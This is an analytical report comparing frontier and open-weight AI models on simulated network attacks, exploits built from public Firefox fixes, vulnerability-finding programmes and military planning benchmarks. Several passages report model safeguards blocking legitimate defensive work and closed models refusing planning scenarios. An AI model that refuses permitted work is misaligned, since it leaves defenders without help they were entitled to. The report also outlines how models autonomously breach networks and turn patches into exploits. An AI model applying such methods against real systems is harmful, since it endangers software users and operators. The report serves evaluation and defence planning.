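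In the first edition, only one model counted as able to carry out the full attack, although 17 of the 18 broke in and four reached full control of the network. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests this is because a model must succeed reliably to get full marks. On his reading of the updated results, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra get full marks, and three other models occasionally complete the attack. One of the three is GLM-5.2, which stalled at around step 11 in AISI's range. It may have done better in Booz Allen's test because the network was easier or because the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and memory) was better. Booz Allen thinks a harness can greatly increase what a model can do.

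Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the US government and urges it, in the paper, to speed up work on AI for both attack and defence. Alarming results are good for the firm's business, which is a reason to discount its forecast, relayed by Sanabria, that all the models will master both halves of the index within six months. The ranking is less suspect, since the firm gains nothing obvious from placing one model above another.

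The largest gap so far may be on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The simulated company follows many recommended defensive practices. Unlike "The Last Ones", the range has no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

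| Model | Full solves | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do in its ranges. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

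AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, build exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

There is no open-weight result on Zero Energy, since AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only the three OpenAI models. GLM-5.3 would probably have failed, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and Sol did better than GLM-5.3 on Irregular's scenarios. This inference relies on two different tests, but it's the best evidence that a frontier model can now take over a network that no open-weight model can.

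It is unclear how long that will last. GPT-6 Astra was available to testers by mid-September 2026. If open-weight models trail it by AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, one will solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. An open-weight model first fully solved "The Last Ones" about three months after Mythos Preview, though much less reliably. Open-weight models can catch up without their developers targeting hacking skills. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data could slow open-weight models' progress, but only if other open-weight developers do the same.

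### Making up for a weaker model with more attempts

Kimi K3 solved "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, and the best closed model solved it in seven. If *p* is the chance of success in one run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 90% and solving for *n* gives the number of runs an attacker needs, rounded up:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

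| Success rate per run | Runs needed for a 90% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2 |
| 30% | 7 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

An attacker with Kimi K3 would need 22 runs to do what the best closed model does in two. AISI and CAISI don't give a cost for Kimi K3, but at GLM-5.2's $46 a run, 22 runs would cost about $1,000. An intelligence agency could easily afford even ten times that. It could also run the attempts in parallel, so the attack need not take eleven times as long. A sevenfold difference in reliability therefore has almost no military value if the only consequence of failure is the cost of computing.

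The figure of 22 runs is very uncertain. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the number of runs needed could be between 4 and roughly 900. The closed models' rates have also varied. A later version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the first version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

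Assuming that attempts are independent is also generous. If a model fails because it doesn't know how to do one step, it will probably fail at the same place next time. An average over many targets doesn't show whether this is happening. GLM-5.3's 50 successes in 410 attempts could mean that it has a 12% chance against every flaw, or that it can reliably exploit about five of the 41 and none of the rest. More attempts would help a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second. Irregular's results have the same ambiguity, since GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the 13 scenarios.

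Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate but not for a rate of zero, which is why Kimi K3's 0 out of 41 on complete exploits matters more than its 1 out of 10 on the range. But failing on all 41 flaws is still compatible with an average success rate of up to about 7%, and a different open-weight model was succeeding regularly within weeks. A zero on a benchmark is therefore good evidence of an advantage at the time of testing, but poor evidence that the advantage will last.

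Failed attempts become expensive when someone is watching the network. A clumsy intruder may trigger an alarm, after which the defenders can close the route, change passwords or disconnect machines. Suppose that some fraction *d* of failed attempts ends the whole campaign in this way, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

$$\frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}$$

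| Share of failures that end the campaign | Attacker who succeeds in 10% of attempts | Attacker who succeeds in 70% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One in ten | 53% | 96% |
| Half | 18% | 82% |
| All | 10% | 70% |

The weaker attacker's chances of success fall sharply even if the defenders catch only a minority of its failed attempts. Detection hurts the stronger attacker much less because it rarely needs a second attempt. The calculation is simplified, since defenders can also interrupt an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but it suggests that the extra reliability of frontier models matters little against a neglected network and a great deal against an alert one. An attacker with many possible targets can avoid this problem by moving on after each alarm, but a force that has to disable a specific command network on a specific night doesn't have that option.

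### Whether long attacks widen the gap

The gap between frontier and open-weight models should be larger on long attacks, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes one run in ten would succeed at each step about 93% of the time, and one that finishes seven in ten would succeed about 99% of the time.

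AISI's July results fit this. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks and more than seven on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points in the same direction, since it found that GLM-5.2 did best on the firm's short, bounded tasks.

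Attack length explains Kimi K3's results less well. It finished the 32-step range once but never built a complete browser exploit, which is a much narrower problem. It failed at the exploit because the task was difficult, and length had little to do with it. Similarly, in Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 tied at finding flaws but differed widely at building exploits from them. A long attack is harder partly because it has more steps and partly because it's more likely to include one the model can't do at all. AISI could not tell from its records which of these made the open-weight models stall.

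Human operators in a military unit can help with both problems. An operator can remind a model what to do next if it loses track of a long plan, and a specialist may be able to do a difficult step by hand if the model gets stuck. Nearly all of these tests measure what a model can do alone, and none compares an experienced team using an open-weight model with the same team using a frontier model. The gap between the teams could well be smaller than the gap between the models. A state that is short of skilled operators, or wants to attack hundreds of networks at once, would benefit much less from human help.

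Long attacks are also difficult for closed models, or were until recently. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol did worse on tasks that required it to stay coherent for a long time or make quick decisions. Sol also had trouble attacking well-defended targets and keeping its attacks hidden. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled Sol's success rate on Irregular's long scenarios and succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, which Sol never solved. The gap between frontier and open-weight models on long attacks has probably widened since July, because frontier models have improved most where open-weight models were weakest.

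### What the ranges leave out

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and UK AISI deliberately built an attack path through it. From Kimi K3's single solve, UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once given access. Zero Energy has no planted path and much better security, but nobody defends it during the attack. Sanabria assumes that nobody defends Booz Allen's network during the attack either.

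Leaving out defenders makes all the models look better than they would be in practice, but it may not help them all equally. If frontier models are better at hiding, the range scores understate their advantage. But if they succeed by trying many things quickly, they may be easy to detect, and a monitored network would reduce their advantage. The published scores don't show which is true, because an attack scores the same whether or not defenders would have noticed it. Testing a frontier model and an open-weight model against the same alert defenders would be more useful to a military planner than another perfect score on an undefended network.

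Military targets also differ from a simulated company in ways that a better range would only partly reproduce. Many run unusual or secret software, and some have no connection to outside networks. The closest test is AISI's "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs power stations and factories. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Getting into such a system is only part of a military operation, which may need the damage to start at a set hour and last for a set time.

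However, real defenders are not always alert. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency broke into two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The testers gained network-wide control in both, and only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the exercise shows that networks without effective monitoring exist outside the laboratory. An open-weight model that succeeds one time in ten may be enough to attack such a network.

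## Trials on real software, in attack and in defence

A simulated network contains only the flaws and defences that its builders put there. Trials on software in everyday use are a better guide to what a model could do in a conflict, but they make it harder to compare models fairly. The most detailed attack trial used an open-weight model, while the largest defence programmes use frontier models, so there is very little evidence of both kinds of model doing the same job.

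### An open-weight model against Firefox and Chrome

Epoch AI's attack trial exploited the patch gap, the time between a security fix appearing in public code and reaching users. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, adds fixes to its public source code before it releases the version that contains them. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone who recognises one as a security fix learns where the flaw is while it is still present in the version people are using.

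Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits from public Firefox fixes. They gave it only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they also gave it a few simple tools and told it to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet. Working alone, the model then had to pick out the security fixes, choose which flaws to use and build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

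GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so an attacker who starts on release day would have at least five days to use the result before the next update.

The six successes are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be. The versions came in pairs, such as 157.0 and its minor update 157.0.1, and every attack on the most recent ones relied on the same additional flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, which should make later attacks harder. The trial also took place offline, with no security team watching.

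The additional flaw is the most important part of the result for a state without frontier access. Using the public fixes alone, GLM-5.3 gained limited control over the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It got past them with an unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports it found by itself in every attempt. An open-weight model can therefore find at least some unknown flaws in a program that professionals have been testing for years.

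The $1,000 price excludes most of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including a realistic test environment and preliminary trials, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. That would deter the unsophisticated hacker they meant to imitate, but it is trivial for an intelligence agency.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those too. This suggests that hardening a program still helps against an open-weight model. An attacker has to get through several layers of protection in turn to reach a file, so one layer that the model can't breach stops the attack.

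This result doesn't show that Chrome is out of reach. If the money had paid for 100 full attempts at the Firefox price and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, one success would cost roughly $33,000 on average. Some of the money probably went on preparation, which would mean fewer attempts and even weaker evidence for a limit. Chrome may also have had fewer useful fixes waiting in public code during those weeks. Ament and colleagues think that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot removed hacking data from that model.

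Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports, citing Anthropic, that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. This appears to contradict the failure in Epoch's test, where the model had to find its own way into the current version. Both results could hold if Anthropic's test started from a known flaw, as ExploitBench does.

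Epoch did not run a frontier model on either browser, so the experiment can't show how much frontier access would have added. A closed model has, however, got further into Chrome's defences. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Together they let an attacker escape the engine's own protective layer, but the attacker would still have to get through the browser's outer layer.

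Frontier models may also have an advantage where the source code is secret. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has shown Mythos working out Windows fixes from the compiled program alone, but they have not tested whether open-weight models can do the same. Most military software is closed, so testing this would be more useful to a defence ministry than another trial on a browser.

### Finding a flaw and confirming one

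Whether attackers or defenders need a frontier model depends partly on how much of the search someone else has already done. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, but offers no test results. Some test results support his view. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Semgrep and Graphistry found that GLM-5.2 performed on a par with leading American models on benchmarks of security investigation and flaw-finding.

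However, benchmark tasks can include part of the answer. The designers of CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 tied, tested one older model with different amounts of information about each flaw. Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* reports that the model succeeded 3% of the time with the least information and 17% with the most.

An invented example shows why an unaided search is so much harder. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units that make up its code, and exactly one contains a serious flaw. A model recognises the flaw 90% of the time when shown that function, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. A researcher who tests it only on the faulty function will see a 90% success rate, while a defender who runs it over the whole program will get about 500 false alarms and, most likely, one correct alarm mixed in with them.

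If a small model spots a flaw that Mythos Preview was credited with finding, but only after someone has shown it the relevant lines, it has only confirmed the flaw. To show that the small model could replace Mythos Preview, a replication would have to give it the whole program and count its false alarms as well as the real flaws it finds.

Mozilla provides the closest thing to a comparison of unaided searches. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 in government tests. On that basis, someone using an open-weight model might have found only a tenth as many flaws as someone using Mythos.

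But Mozilla searched two different versions and may have searched the later one harder, and the search method can matter as much as the model. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws. Agents that shared information found 266, nearly 13 times as many, using about four times as much computing. If better coordination can make that much difference, a tenfold difference between two searches at Mozilla is only moderate evidence of a difference between the models.

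Cheaper models can also search the same code many times. Albert Ziegler of the security firm XBOW told Johnson that such models can now overtake a frontier model this way, which didn't work half a year earlier because open-source models got lost in long tasks. A tester can often check a suspected flaw by making the program crash, but sorting through the crashes still takes a lot of work. In one search that Noze describes, 759 crashes across 60 projects yielded nine new flaws.

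Frontier models probably have an advantage at finding flaws unaided, but the public evidence doesn't establish how large it is. A published fix reduces that advantage because it shows attackers where to look. Even if the defender needed a frontier model to find the flaw, an attacker then needs only a model good enough to understand the fix.

### The defenders' head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that early access to frontier models can protect the software everyone depends on. Selected defenders get a model before attackers have anything comparable, and use it to find and fix flaws. If this works, a few months of early access will have a lasting benefit, because many of the flaws that a similar open-weight model could have found will be fixed before it is released.

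Anthropic started Project Glasswing on this basis in April 2026. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. In June the company added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. One of these models found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder greater control of a machine.

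Glasswing's head start for defenders lasted less than five months. By the end of August, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also gave defenders a head start, sharing GLM-5.3 with selected security partners about two weeks before anyone could download it.

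Mozilla's head start still left Firefox open to attack. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview in the spring, but in the autumn an open-weight model broke into six consecutive versions, partly through a flaw that Mozilla hadn't known about. Mozilla may have introduced that flaw after the spring search. Software that changes every week needs to be searched repeatedly because each change can add new flaws.

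Access rules can also stop defenders from using a head start. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of requests for advanced security work, such as combining flaws into an attack, even for defenders in Daybreak's lower tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in the higher tier, completed 95%. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) reports that when Hugging Face, an American AI company, investigated a break-in, safeguards on the commercial models blocked the analysis. The security team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Ondrejka's firm sells AI planning software to military commands and would benefit from looser access rules, but the case does show an open-weight model doing urgent defensive work that safeguards blocked on better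 models.

Even a successful head start in fixing flaws may bring no military advantage, because rivals use much of the same software. If an American company finds and fixes a flaw in Linux, Chinese servers running Linux also become safer once their operators install the update. A state gains an edge only by fixing code that its rival doesn't use, such as the software in its own command systems, or by installing shared fixes sooner.

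A state that wants to attack would instead keep the flaw secret and use it until somebody else found it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides limited evidence of how often others find the same flaw. By September, Anthropic's public records listed 202 fixed flaws, and developers had patched 18 of the flaws in those records before Anthropic reported them, so such overlap was fairly common. Nobody has published how many of the 18 were found with AI, or with which models.

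### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, with a ledger that tracks individual reports. The table combines the dashboard's figures with earlier ones from Openwall (2026), a security site that quoted the dashboard in May, and from Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck.

| | 22 May | Garrity's September count | 2 November |
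|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) focuses on the last row, where only 15 more fixes appeared in two months while the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000. These figures make repairs seem to have nearly stopped. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the ledger's 217 fixes count only flaws marked "fixed", whereas Anthropic's 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. By the wider count, maintainers fixed 208 flaws in those two months.

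That is still very slow. At about 100 fixes a month, the 4,458 unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported would take about three and a half years to clear, but open-weight models catch up in months. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, the wider count stood at roughly 421. That is a fair measure of what Anthropic's scanning had achieved before a comparable model was free to download.

VulnCheck also interprets the rise in duplicate findings, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether other models can find what Mythos finds.

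Many of the unpatched reports may not deserve a fix. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed by November, but these were only about 17% of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without this check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had analysed 34 reports, of which 19 were not security flaws and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Garrity found that it rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

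Some of the finds were serious. Mythos Preview showed how to forge security certificates accepted by wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, which would have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. Maintainers seem to patch the worst flaws sooner. As of May, they had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them, compared with 6% of all reported flaws.

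The ledger covers only Anthropic's scans of open-source code, where repair is slowest, and leaves out what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic reports that business customers used an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. OpenAI says people marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, but doesn't say how many were dangerous. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell tools that find them, so each has a reason to prefer its own way of counting.

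### Why repair may matter more than the model

A person usually has to reproduce a flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Users then have to install the fix before it protects them. Anthropic found that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to slow down its reports. The company says human review is the step that limits how fast it can disclose flaws.

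A simple calculation shows how this limits the value of a better model. Take the flaws that an attacker's model could find. If the defender finds a share *f* of them and fixes a share *r* of those in time, the share still open to attack is

$$1 - f \times r$$

The table uses 12% as the lower repair rate because maintainers had patched about that share of Anthropic's reports by November. The other figures are assumptions.

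| Share of flaws the defender finds | Share of those it fixes in time | Share still open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 93% |
| 90% | 12% | 89% |
| 60% | 80% | 52% |
| 90% | 80% | 28% |

A much better model barely helps at the low repair rate, but it nearly halves the number of flaws left open at the high one. A defender that repairs slowly would therefore do better to spend its money on engineers and faster updates than on frontier access, while one that repairs quickly has good reason to want the best model available.

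Finding flaws faster than users can install the fixes may help attackers, because each published fix can help them locate the flaw it repairs. Anthropic's count of patched flaws doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, describes a related problem in which developers repair the main copy of a program but not a version people still use. Searching for such gaps used to be very hard and is now easy. The danger is greatest where updates are slow. KIberblick reports that Epoch's researchers were especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months.

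Developers can reduce this risk without a better model. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, releasing them faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. A defence ministry that controls both its code and its machines can do all this more easily than an open-source project.

### Whether frontier models can make the repairs

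If frontier models could also write and check the fixes, access to them might speed up the slow part of defence. AI companies are moving in that direction. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free Anthropic scanner, launched in October, that sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report, though they still have to decide whether the fix is right.

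In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested how far patches proposed by AI models can be trusted. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in real software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. The models had the full source code but not the official fix. In some runs they had a single try, and in others they could test and revise their patch. The researchers counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour.

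The two models rarely met that standard. They often closed some routes and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Some repairs changed the program in ways that were hard to notice. The researchers concluded that a highly automated repair process was more likely to cause new problems or hide old ones than to fix a known flaw. A repair that only appears to work can be worse than none, because the defender stops looking for the flaw.

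Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing flaws whose official fixes involved several parts of a program, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones. The two models did most of the grading themselves, with people reviewing disagreements, which adds some uncertainty to the results. Both models are well behind the frontier of December 2026. Companies that use AI on their own code have made large numbers of fixes, which suggests that supervised repair already works for many simpler flaws.

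Mierczuk and colleagues didn't test an open-weight model, so their results can't show whether a defender needs a frontier model for repairs. A frontier model may help, because reliability matters more in repair than in most attacks. A weak attacker can try again after a failed exploit, but a defender who installs a bad patch on a command system may not learn of the mistake until an enemy exploits it.

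For weapons and command systems, writing the patch may be a small part of the delay. If approval took the 12 months that Graylin reports for American military security certification, a model that cut the writing time from two weeks to an hour would shorten the whole process by less than 4%.

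## Experiments in operational planning and wargaming

A military staff can't test a campaign plan before relying on it the way engineers can test a software repair, because nobody knows how the enemy will respond until it does. Researchers therefore judge AI planning with experts' checklists and simulated battles, which provide weaker evidence than a working exploit does.

### What a planning staff does

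American staffs follow the Joint Planning Process. In mission analysis, the staff reads its orders, the intelligence reports and the list of available forces, and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. It identifies which tasks the orders state or imply, what the force must and must not do, which facts are established, what the staff has to assume, and what the commander still needs to find out. The staff then drafts several complete candidate plans, called courses of action, and plays them through against the enemy's likely responses. After the commander chooses one, the staff turns it into detailed orders and keeps revising them as events disrupt the plan.

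Mission analysis covers many factors, but few depend on one another, so a staff that overlooks one allied government can still get most of the rest right. Later planning involves longer chains of dependent steps. Moving a brigade overseas, for example, requires the right ships at a port that can load them, escorts and fuel along the route, and ammunition that arrives before the troops who need it. An early delay disrupts every step after it. Revising the plan adds more dependencies, because each change has to fit the orders that units are already carrying out.

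### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has 50 steps and an error in any of them ruins it. If a planner gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability *p*⁵⁰. That is about 61% if the planner's accuracy per step is 99%, and about 22% if it is 97%. A two-point drop in accuracy per step, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, cuts the plan's success rate by almost two-thirds.

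Real staffs check each other's work. If reviewers catch and fix a share *c* of the errors, the chance of success becomes

$$\left(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\right)^{50}$$

| Share of errors that reviewers fix | Planner right 99% of the time | Planner right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 22% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 98% | 93% |

The weaker planner does better with reviewers who fix 80% of errors than the stronger planner does without reviewers. A state with an older model and good staff officers may therefore lose little by not having a frontier model.

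Assuming that errors are independent also makes long plans look worse than they are. Errors tend to cluster, since one misread order can spoil a dozen steps. For the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more plans free of errors, although the affected plans contain more of them. Many errors also aren't fatal. Reviewers can catch some, but they find a wrong figure much more easily than a missing consideration, so they will catch fewer errors if a planner's mistakes are mostly omissions.

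### Frontier and open-weight models on the same problem

Very few published studies give frontier and open-weight models the same military planning problem, and none covers the whole planning process. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) states that researchers have largely not explored AI that follows official planning procedure through the entire cycle.

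The best comparison of models is *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests mission analysis. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, from the companies Scale AI and Data Machines, gave 20 models ten invented crises involving real countries. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory, and the model had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words. Experts had listed 1,100 things that good briefs should contain and 157 mistakes they should avoid, such as presenting an uncertain intelligence judgement as fact. Each required item adds 2, 5 or 9 points, and each mistake subtracts 5 or 9. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible, so a perfect brief scores 1.

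| Model | Access | Score | Listed mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 0.574 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.540 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.514 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 0.505 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0.485 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 0.481 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.460 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 0.428 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.370 | 4.6 |

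GLM-5.3 came fourth, 0.07 behind the leader. With only ten crises, each score is uncertain by about 0.08, so the test can't show that any of the top few models is better than the next. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of GLM-5.3 in long simulated cyberattacks but was no better here, so a large lead in hacking evidently doesn't guarantee one in staff work.

The word limit may hide part of the frontier models' advantage. Without it, Claude Opus 5 rose to first place with 0.699, while the average model gained about 0.10. If GLM-5.3 gained the average amount, it would score about 0.60, leaving it further behind Opus 5 than it was under the limit. Longer briefs also tended to score higher, so some of that gap could come from length. A commander with time to read only 3,000 words wouldn't benefit from the extra material, but the officers who develop the plan might.

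Safeguards reduced one frontier model's performance more than a lag of several months would. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs, including every brief for one of the ten crises. On the other nine crises, excluding the cut-off briefs, it scored 0.510, level with Claude Opus 5.

All the models were much better at reporting than at anticipating. Together, they supplied 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. They did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to find out (31%) and also did badly at identifying upcoming decisions (38%). About 60% of the failures were plain omissions. In a crisis set around Cuba, a document named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited that passage three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners", an omission that a reviewer checking the citations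 would not have caught.

Pruet and colleagues assumed that more computing power could provide the foresight to set military traps, but extra computing improved scores very little in this test. Raising a model's reasoning effort from low to high changed its score by at most 0.08, and sometimes lowered it, even though the amount of reasoning grew ten- to a hundredfold. Newer models did score higher, with GPT-6 Astra beating GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released about six months earlier, by 0.115. A six-month lag at staff work would therefore matter, but open-weight models were not that far behind, since GLM-5.3 had already beaten GPT-5.4 by an even larger margin.

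These scores can't show how any of the models compares with a human staff, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs. A planning team needs a week or more to write one. They used GPT-5.6 to grade the briefs and checked its grades against those of four trained planners. It agreed with the majority 78% of the time, and the planners often disagreed among themselves. Graders from two other AI companies produced almost the same ranking, so favouritism towards OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain the ranking.

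An earlier test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer advantage for closed models. It asked nine models for a tactical decision in each of 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of the force.

| Type of scenario | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
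|---|---|---|---|
| Forces of similar size | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| One side more than three times as strong | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Open or desert terrain | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Cities | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The gap roughly doubled as the problems got harder, as one would expect if weaker models stall on difficult planning. But Li and colleagues used older open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, so the result may no longer hold. They also used three of the tested models as graders, two of them closed, which could have favoured the closed models. They date all their tests to January and February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's release in early March. The widening gap is suggestive, but the experiment needs to be repeated with current models and independent graders.

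The closed models also refused more of the scenarios (8% to 18%) than the large open-weight models did (3% to 5%). Models small enough to run on a laptop refused almost nothing but were close to useless, scoring below 0.25 on average. Better frontier models wouldn't help a unit cut off from its network unless they could be run locally.

### The US Air Force's trials against human planners

The US Air Force has tested AI tools against human battle managers in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Their plans cover minutes or hours, so the trials are better evidence about rapid tactical decisions than about campaigns.

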